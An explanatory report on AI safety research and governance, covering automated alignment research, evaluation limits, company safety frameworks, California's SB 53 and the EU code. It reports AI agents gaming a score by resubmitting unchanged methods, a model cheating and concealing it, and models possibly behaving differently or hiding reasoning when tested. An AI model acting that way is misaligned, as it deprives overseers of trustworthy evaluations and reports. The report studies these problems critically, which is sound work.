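In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents some of the work of making models safer (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Chen and Kirchner did the research at Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship programme, and Wen is at Berkeley. They chose ten common kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

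For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. Separate software scored the result on several public tests, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

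A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored 50%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by training the model for a single test.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods helped in nearly all of the simulated conversations the researchers used as a final check.

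Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each figure for the agents is the best of about 150 attempts.

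In a separate experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version scored 65% for alignment on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The comparison covers only those ten problems, so it doesn't show that a cheap automated process could replace the rest of Anthropic's work.

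University laboratories could check much of this. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and running five agents for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 in model fees, at about $4 an hour for each agent. But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8.

The method may not work for the most serious risks. Agents need a score to improve, and new or rare misbehaviour has no test to provide one. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment far slower than a half-hour training run. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

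*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) had already described a worse possibility in May. Some alignment questions have answers that can't be reliably checked, so automated research on them could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing problems that already have tests. But their agents still tried to cheat, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from those 39 attempts, but the software may have missed other cheating.

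### What if a model recognises the test?

A test is much less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The model might follow the rules until people start to use it, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

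A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise suspicious reasoning in training, because the model may learn to leave it out. Developers can also monitor a model in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise a test.

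METR drew some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, so METR reasoned that the company would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. This argument is fair for clumsy misbehaviour but much weaker for a model that hides its behaviour well, because the cases OpenAI caught do not show what it missed. METR partly accepts this point, and says it may worry more if later models seem to misbehave far less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks the usual pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

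### Does failing a test show that a model is safe?

In April, Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on an industrial control system. The institute warned at the time that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems. By May, the newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so a safety case that relied on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks.

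A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little computing power, poor tools or unclear instructions. Testers sometimes choose to impose such limits. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time, and concedes that this limit understates what the models can do.

Testers can give the model every reasonable advantage, including a large budget, good tools and many attempts. If it still fails, the evidence that it lacks the tested ability is much stronger, but only until someone improves the model or its tools. A developer that relies on such a result should therefore state the test conditions and repeat the test after any important change.

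Developers can also leave a margin of safety by setting the threshold below the level at which they expect real danger. They will then sometimes restrict a model that would have done no harm, including for people who want to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. But a threshold set at the level of danger would leave no room for a jump like the one between April and May.

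## How did company safety frameworks become standard practice, and do they bind?

A nonprofit developed the idea of a safety framework, Anthropic became the first company to publish one, and governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. These have pushed companies to build safeguards, but they bind only loosely, because the company that writes a framework also interprets it and can rewrite it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise.

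### From a nonprofit's idea to twelve companies

Much of the idea came from METR, which went by the name ARC Evals until December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September of that year, describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

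- limits, meaning the findings that would make it unsafe to build more capable models;
- the protections that the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks;
- the tests that would give early warning of a dangerous capability;
- the response, including a pause if the developer can't improve its protections in time;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its promises.

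Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023 according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). By then METR had been discussing the idea with several organisations. It credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre METR grew out of.

The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Those who wanted a moratorium could support it because development would stop if tests found a serious danger, and those who thought it too early to worry could support it because development would otherwise continue. Both groups had to trust the tests, but METR admitted that nobody yet knew whether tests could catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month later, it edited the post after some readers worried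 that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) recalls that both came "within a few months" of its own, although Google DeepMind's took eight. Later that May, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced pledges from 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. But since companies set their own thresholds, the pledge could be stricter for some than for others.

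### What experts already agreed on

Specialists had agreed on most of the elements of company safety frameworks before Anthropic or METR published anything about them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. They invited 92 experts to rate 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023 they received 51 replies, a 55.4% response rate.

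The average rating was 1.39, and all but one of the practices had majority support. The table shows the five practices with the highest average ratings and the five with the lowest.

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Put safety restrictions on how people use models | 1.8 |
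| Have people attack models to find weaknesses (red teaming) | 1.8 |
| Notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.9 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise a model | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

A pause in development when tests find dangerous capabilities, the central idea of a responsible scaling policy, received 1.6.

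The survey shows that a small professional community largely agreed on what AI companies should do, which is useful to someone drafting a standard. It can't show that any of the practices works. The statements were also abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised the level of agreement. Two people could strongly agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities but disagree about which capabilities, which tests and what result should stop a release.

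The choice of experts also affects the results. The researchers concede that they probably favoured people they knew, and suggest that later surveys include more specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at leading AI companies. These respondents gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16), perhaps partly because the researchers took some of the practices from what the companies were already doing or planning.

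Company staff were less keen on some practices that would restrict their employers. They rated a pause at 1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, and notifying a government body at 0.5, while academics rated it at 1.5. But they were keener than academics on giving independent researchers access to deployed models. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were small, so the results are at most suggestive.

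### How one threshold works

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons has already changed how the company releases its models. Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic starts with quick tests of biological knowledge. Its models now pass most of these, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials like the one in the previous section take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

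In May 2025 the company activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, without waiting for a clear answer. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a *TIME* report that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger them, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. The safeguards include filters, stronger security against theft, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and exemptions for trusted users.

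The company's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, both of which must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic can also change the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees would be able to steal it. That is plausible, but the company made the standard easier to meet just as it first had to comply with it.

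Even so, this case is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build more accurate filters, and says some other companies have introduced similar filters for biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can at least see that the filters exist and try to get past them.

### A Chinese framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has much the same structure as Western frameworks. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and more controlled deployment, and a "red line" marks a risk so serious that a developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework also covers risks found in Western ones, such as cyberattacks,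 biological weapons and loss of control.

The Chinese framework treats large-scale persuasion and manipulation as a severe risk, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. When the Chinese laboratory tested recent models against its framework that summer, most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none crossed a red line for any of the risks. An American company using OpenAI's framework and a Chinese company using the laboratory's could therefore test the same model and flag different risks.

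The two documents also have different purposes. OpenAI's describes what the company will do, while the Shanghai framework offers guidance to any developer of general-purpose AI. The framework can recommend a pause, but a Chinese company hasn't promised anything until it adopts the framework. The similarities still matter for international agreements, because negotiators who already share the idea of a threshold can concentrate on where to set it.

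### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic revised its framework.

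The criteria fall into four groups. The table shows the median for each group and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would receive if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
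| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The imaginary company would score 54% overall, three times the median. At least one real company has already made each of the commitments behind this score, which weakens any claim that better frameworks are impractical. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could probably close it without new science. The experts surveyed in 2023 supported having a chief risk officer (1.4) and an internal audit team (1.3). More than two years later, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

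The frameworks' wording is another weakness. Companies often write that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that they have broken a promise. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors'. If they all do this, standards could fall across the industry without any company failing to meet its own.

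The scores depend partly on the graders' choices. The graders adapted their criteria from a risk management scheme that draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Siméon Campos, a SaferAI researcher, was lead author of that scheme and a co-author of the ratings. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies were likely to score badly against the standards of industries with decades of practice. The graders also assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, so a company with excellent security that writes little about it would score low.

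The overall ceiling of 54% also depends on weighting the four groups equally. If governance counted for half and the other groups shared the rest, the same imaginary company would score about 61%. If risk analysis counted for half, it would score about 49%. Different weights could also change the order of companies with similar scores, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little. The researchers published a reason for every score, so readers can change any they disagree with.

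The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, covers companies' safety practices more broadly, with 33 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Wallsten reports that in the summer 2025 edition, the best of seven companies received a C+, and none scored above D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

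The C+ and the 34% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things on different scales. The index gives existential safety its own domain, as one would expect from an organisation so worried about extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely might accept every D in that domain but give the domain less weight. In both exercises, even the best company was far from a good score, which should concern people with either view.

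### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

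Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would produce wider agreement, because a company that crossed one would have evidence to show governments and competitors. But the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company may also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

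If crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, its staff also have a strong incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy could therefore have given a misleading picture of the risk.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, but stronger security for more capable models is now only a recommendation to the industry. The company also promises two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

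Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

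Some accounts, including Wallsten's, mention only the first of these. Neither applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the situation Anthropic fears, and the policy leaves the company free to continue in it. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which is more a statement of intent than a commitment.

Much now depends on the definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally made training nine times as effective each year, progress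 would count as doubled only if training became 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a single year.

The same version specifies that the second test measures the actual pace of progress. If AI greatly sped up research but other problems slowed it by as much, progress would not count as doubled. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but a demanding one, given that it also determines when the company must delay a model. The definition also affects outside scrutiny, because the policy automatically requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

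### Was the old pledge ever binding?

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Wallsten argued that it shows how weak the case for relying on self-governance is, because the company that pioneered voluntary safety commitments gave way to competitive pressure. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following its rivals. It quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told *TIME* that a halt to training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who read an early draft, took the change as a sign that Anthropic thinks it needs to be in "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk aren't keeping up with the models.

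Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

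The earlier texts support him on the first point. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. So Anthropic had weakened the pledge well before February 2026, in a clause that few people noticed. The company did little to correct the public's stronger reading of the pledge, as Williams and Freund observe, and it benefited from that reading for more than two years.

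METR had foreseen the problem. In a 2023 post, it suggested that a policy could let a developer continue if other companies' models had become too dangerous, but only after the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A company that used such a clause would still have kept its word, but having to make this public admission would have discouraged companies from using it.

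Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, the nonprofit behind the 2023 survey, first saw the update as bad news and later became more positive. They mainly argue that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. Under an escape clause like the old one, they argue, Anthropic would have been tempted to claim that its model added little to the risk from its competitors' models, even if it added a lot. This temptation remains under version 3.0, because the company can still use that argument to justify going ahead, but it now has to publish the argument, say how it sees the absolute risk, and get approval from the board and the trust.

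Williams and Freund's concerns are at least as persuasive. If a company stops work at great loss to itself, governments are likely to notice the warning. A long report that finds a high risk and explains why the company is continuing will get much less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, without hurting its competitive position.

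The policy has changed four more times since February, in ways that both strengthened and weakened it. The April changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers as well as to request reviews. In July the company stopped promising to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic lists these changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification, which an outsider could easily miss if the company didn't publish a list of changes.

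### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. These commitments are old enough to show whether companies keep such promises. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. The commitments came two months before the first responsible scaling policy and had no thresholds that would require a company to stop.

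An early evaluation found that some companies had done much more than others to keep these promises, and that compliance was related to when a company had signed, according to Wallsten. He takes this as evidence that not all the companies acted in good faith. The differences could also arise because the first seven signatories included several of the largest developers, which had more staff for the work and already did some of what they promised. In that case, the commitments may have described existing good practices more than they led to new ones.

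Outsiders can judge a company's compliance only from what it makes public. They can see whether it has published a report on a new model, but they can't easily tell how well it protects the model from theft, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A low security score may therefore mean that a company's security is poor, or only that it has disclosed little about it.

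Companies' own frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, so they should be easier to enforce. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company is less likely to be fined if its framework says it "may consider" a measure than if it says it "will" take it.

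## How does institute research reach laws and international agreements?

Research reaches lawmakers by four main routes. A government can commission a report from academics or ask them to draft the rules. Several governments can sponsor a scientific assessment together. Companies also press for laws that reflect their own research and practices. The first route is easiest to trace in California, where legislators adopted much of what a group of academics recommended on disclosure but little of what it recommended on outside checks.

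### The California Report

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his veto message. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

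California Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a study. It produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 after a public draft in March.

The report's central idea is "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so they should publish what they know, and outsiders should be able to check it. In support, Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies, which documented the risks of climate change internally. They also cite seat belts to show that a safety rule needn't make a product less useful. They took no position on any particular bill.

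Their main evidence that developers disclose too little came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also had Rishi Bommasani as first author. In 2024, the developers it covered averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities came from the companies. Bommasani and colleagues noted that, between the draft and the final version, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons. They cited OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving such help, and Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Company research therefore reached the legislature partly through academics, who probably could not repeat the tests.

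### What SB 53 took up and left out

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it is strictest for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main recommendations with the law.

| Recommendation in the California Report | Provision in SB 53 | Taken up? |
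|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices, security and test results | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Mostly |
| Developers report serious incidents, and users may do so too | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report | Mostly |
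| Whistleblower protection covers more than illegal acts, and perhaps more than employees | Employees who work on critical safety risks can report a substantial danger even if it breaks no law; contractors have no protection | Partly |
| Thresholds fit the aim of the law, can change, and don't rely on computing power alone | Computing power decides who is covered and revenue decides who has the strictest duties; a state department reviews the definitions every year | Partly |
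| Third parties assess the risks of models | Large developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but needn't use any | Very little |
| Good-faith researchers get a safe harbour from bans and lawsuits | None | No |
| Developers or distributors disclose where and how people use models | Developers must state only the intended uses | Very little |

Legislators also borrowed the report's wording for the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose opening findings repeat five of the report's eight principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key ways to increase transparency, but the law's version leaves out third-party evaluations. Another principle described transparency as part of a "trust-but-verify approach", a phrase the legislators also cut.

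The law also borrows from research, less obviously, in how it handles thresholds. When the state's Department of Technology reviews who the law should cover, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the same three considerations.

An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, which the Assembly committee described as in line with the report. Legislators removed this requirement and several other provisions in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections. They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) now counts only if it leads to death or injury.

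Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition, because too many weak reports can hide the important ones. This is sensible, but thefts of frontier models are unlikely to be common enough to cause that problem, and a theft is the kind of early warning that an incident system should catch.

The law also does little to make usage data available. The report suggested, for example, that services that host models could publish regular usage figures. A developer can comply with SB 53 by stating a model's intended uses, which may be very different from how people actually use it.

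### Who else shaped the law?

SB 53 also drew on sources other than the report. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced it, had also written SB 1047, which already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The Assembly committee named the EU's AI Act as another inspiration. Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The report's influence is clearest in the bill's wording and its review of thresholds, and is harder to separate from these other influences elsewhere in the bill. The report also gave the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, a respectable reason to sign the milder SB 53.

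The law's main requirement was modeled on what companies already did. The law's findings describe published safety frameworks as an existing "industry best practice", and a developer can meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in its system card. Anthropic supported the bill because it would require every large developer to do what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The company argued that without such a law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

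Anthropic also told the legislature that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. This is only partly true, because someone still has to verify what a company discloses. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the Attorney General sue, but an official would first need a reason to doubt what the company had published. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

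The bill's opponents also gained a good deal. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, used the report to argue against SB 53. They accurately quoted the report's warning that company size is generally a poor threshold, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. But Bommasani and colleagues had also written that exemptions for small businesses may suit a law that aims to protect startups, and one of SB 53's stated aims is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The report's principles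 were broad enough that both sides could find support for what they already wanted.

Newsom then presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as similar. The version that New York's legislature first passed was stricter in some respects. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, extended whistleblower protection to contractors, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act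 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Academics draft the EU's code

Academics had a more direct role in Europe, where they wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of these models but leaves much of the detail to the code. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Marietje Schaake of Stanford and Bommasani, as chairs and vice-chairs of four drafting groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on three drafts before the Commission published the final code in July 2025.

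Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security covers only models that the act classes as posing "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This chapter closely resembles a company safety framework, but it requires developers to report to a regulator and normally to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

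Companies wanted a shorter code with fewer outside assessments and no duties beyond those in the act. Meta refused to sign the final version, claiming it created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause major parts of the act for two years. Civil society groups objected that the drafts made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest.

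Neither side got everything it wanted in the final code, which requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework that April, but by signing the code it agreed to assess manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four. Developers must also consider other risks, but they have more freedom to decide which of those matter.

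Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The act's duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers could give the code far more force than SB 53, if the Commission is willing to use them.

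### Assessments for many governments

Scientific assessments aim, more modestly, to give governments a common account of the evidence. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and is chaired by Bengio. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the UK government commissioned the latest edition, and its secretariat sits partly in UK AISI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominating countries named in the report include China but not the United States.

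The nominees cannot veto the AI report's text. Outside specialists review early drafts, then the panel, companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers comment on a full draft. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have complete discretion over what they publish. The report doesn't claim to represent the views of any government or of every writer. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which is slower but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown.

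The report makes no policy recommendations, so its team never has to agree on what governments should do and can leave disagreements in the text. California's working group valued the first edition, from January 2025, for stating where experts disagreed as well as where they agreed. The 2026 team also has a wide range of opinion. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, see AI as a normal technology, while Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are also on the team, are much more worried about losing control of it.

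Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices law. An interim update had already warned that it was uncertain how well companies' safety frameworks worked in practice, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The report's 2026 edition also says that developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. This secrecy limits even a very careful assessment, because scientists can summarise only the evidence they can see.

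The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is narrower than the first, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, which Bengio and colleagues leave to others, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created this panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They produce a yearly report for a UN meeting on AI governance and, like Bengio and colleagues, must avoid telling governments what to do. Because the panel answers to the General Assembly, countries without a large AI industry have more say in it than they would in a project run from London and Montreal.

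An assessment without recommendations can still influence a law. The first International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while those who wait for proof may be too late. Five months later, the California Report quoted this passage at length. The Assembly committee also quoted it in its analysis of SB 53, and used the Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The law's findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

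Chinese researchers take part in much of this work. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the report's writers, works at Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai safety framework. Zhang and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan also helped plan the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from an April 2025 conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of leading American AI companies.

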